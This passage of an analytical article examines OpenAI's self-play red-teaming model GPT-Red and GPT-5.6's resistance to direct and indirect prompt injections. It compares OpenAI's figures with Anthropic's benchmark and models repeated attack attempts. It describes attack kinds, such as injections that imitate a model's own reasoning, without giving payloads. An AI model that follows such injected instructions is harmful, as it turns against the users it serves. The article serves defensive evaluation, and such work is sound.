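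GPT-Red had first practised on a simulation that closely resembled the real agent and let GPT-Red see the agent's tool calls. An ordinary customer wouldn't have had that simulation. The test shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system, but it involved only one agent. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said in its post that new safeguards were being tested.

### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

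OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play that did not include GPT-5.6, then used the finished attacker to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. This last step resembles the older two-step procedure, except that the attacker had learned through self-play.

OpenAI's main results for GPT-5.6 are below. A direct prompt injection is a user message that tries to override the developer's instructions. An indirect prompt injection is an attack contained in material the agent reads.

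| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Indirect injections in the copied competition | GPT-Red | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and domain | GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | An earlier trained attacker | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% |
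| Replayed attacks from the competition | People | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

About one direct attack in 2,000 (0.05%) worked. This shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, but GPT-Red had helped train the model, so other attackers might still do well against it.

The third row comes from a harder test. OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, along with all agentic coding tasks. In the worst of these tests, nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 but less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6.

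These tests show that GPT-5.6's resistance carries over to stronger attacks and new kinds of task, but not whether it carries over to a different attacker, because GPT-Red wrote all the attacks. GPT-Red was trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, which is the kind of test that KataGo's defences failed.

The human attacks avoid this circularity, but people wrote them for older models and OpenAI replayed them unchanged. Someone attacking GPT-5.6 directly would try something else after the first attempt failed. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks didn't always work a second time even on the model they had originally fooled, so some would probably have failed even if the model hadn't improved. They also gave each developer the attacks on its own models to help make those models more robust, although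 OpenAI describes the competition dataset as held out. The perfect score therefore shows only that GPT-5.6 resists a collection of old attacks, and new human attacks might still succeed.

These tests also don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models that differ from it in many other ways. A better comparison would be to train two copies of GPT-5.6, one with GPT-Red's attacks and one with the same number of attacks from an ordinary prompted model.

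The post says that the extra robustness did not reduce general ability or willingness to carry out legitimate requests, but it gives no figures for over-refusal.

### Which model first used the attacks

OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red before GPT-5.6, though it is unclear when this began. The *GPT-Red* post says they contributed to every production model since GPT-5.3, but the *GPT-Red* paper twice gives GPT-5.2 as the starting point.

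The difference affects how much of the progress we can attribute to self-play. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of known prompt injections that each model resisted. "Connectors" are links to services such as email. The second test uses stronger attacks.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
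| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2. According to the post, this was before any version of GPT-Red was involved, but according to the paper, an early version may have contributed. The disagreement matters less for the harder test, where most of the improvement came after GPT-5.2.

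OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to find attacks by December 2025, when it described the approach in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent. This doesn't establish which production model first trained on the attacks. GPT-5.1 is the safest baseline because it came before the start dates in both accounts.

### An outside check from a competitor

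All the results for GPT-5.6 so far are OpenAI's own. The most useful outside figures come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them from the system card for Claude Opus 5. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark behind these figures with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

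The table shows these results alongside OpenAI's own figures for indirect attacks by GPT-Red, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol is the largest GPT-5.6 model, and Terra and Luna are cheaper ones.

| Model | Anthropic's test: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | OpenAI's test: average success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
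| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |

On Anthropic's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5. The three GPT-5.6 models also ranked in the reverse of their order against GPT-Red. Luna, which did best against GPT-Red, was by far the easiest to break with Anthropic's collection of attacks. Doing well against GPT-Red is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do against attacks from other sources.

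This comparison calls for caution because Anthropic chose the test and its own models came out best. GPT-5.5 had also probably already trained on attacks from an earlier version of GPT-Red, so the small gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 doesn't measure the method's whole effect. The two tests give roughly similar results for Sol's overall robustness, with a single attack attempt succeeding 3.1% of the time on Anthropic's benchmark, but they differ on whether GPT-5.6 was a large improvement.

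These figures date from July and August 2026 and don't cover OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

A success rate of a few per cent sounds low, but attackers can usually try more than once. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, rounding its rate to 3.8%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

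$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.038, this gives about 32% for 10 attempts and 98% for 100.

The calculation assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack. Suppose instead that attempts never succeed in half of the scenarios and succeed 7.6% of the time in the other half. The average success rate per attempt is still 3.8%, but the average chance of at least one success in a scenario is about 27% after 10 attempts and 50% after 100, and further attempts can't raise it above 50%.

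Measured results show the same pattern. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are Gray Swan's, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the other two models are from Anthropic's benchmark.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
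| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

In each case, the formula overestimates the attacker's success, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the error is much larger at 100 attempts than at 10. Even so, Sol's measured rate rises more than sixfold between one attempt and 15.

In one of OpenAI's experiments, a frozen attacker that learned from its failures and kept revising its attack succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries on independent attacks. The gap widened as the number of queries grew. But if someone sends one message to thousands of people whose assistants all use the same model, the message may fool many of those assistants or almost none.

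Developers don't always publish the figures needed to judge this. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 didn't show how success rates changed over repeated attempts.

### Stated limits and the decision to keep GPT-Red internal

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge in MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation or use images. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, GPT-Red had less training on both, and on jailbreaks, which try to get a model to give harmful help it should refuse. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as recent predecessors on a test of multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI calls this test a work in progress, but the result is what one would expect if training against GPT-Red helps mainly with the kinds of attack it practised.

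According to the paper, all its evaluations contain some mix of wrong labels, ambiguous cases and unreliable rewards, which can keep any model from a perfect score. These problems matter most when attack success rates are very low. If graders misjudge even one attempt in a thousand, their errors could outnumber the attacks that really succeeded when the success rate is 0.05%.

OpenAI ran its automated red-teaming exercise on the models without the safeguards its products put around them, so the success rates are higher than real attackers should achieve. Such safeguards can include monitoring, limits on what an agent may do and requests for the user's approval, and they may prevent harm even when an attack fools the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in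 Anthropic's own software. That was a different test from the 15-attempt benchmark, so the two results don't show how much the safeguards contributed.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases and has no plans to publish it. The separation avoids Paulus and colleagues' objection to using one model as both attacker and defender. Keeping GPT-Red private also denies real attackers a powerful tool, and one of its creators told MIT Technology Review that training a copy would not be easy.

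Secrecy is less effective at keeping others from discovering individual kinds of attack. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, but an outside team developed a very similar attack at around the same time. Contestants in the human competition also used the idea, and Dziemian and colleagues found that it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified.

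Because GPT-Red is private, outsiders can't repeat the 84% result or run GPT-Red against other companies' models. They can test GPT-5.6 with their own attacks, as Anthropic did, but only OpenAI can run the experiment that would show how much of GPT-5.6's robustness comes from self-play.
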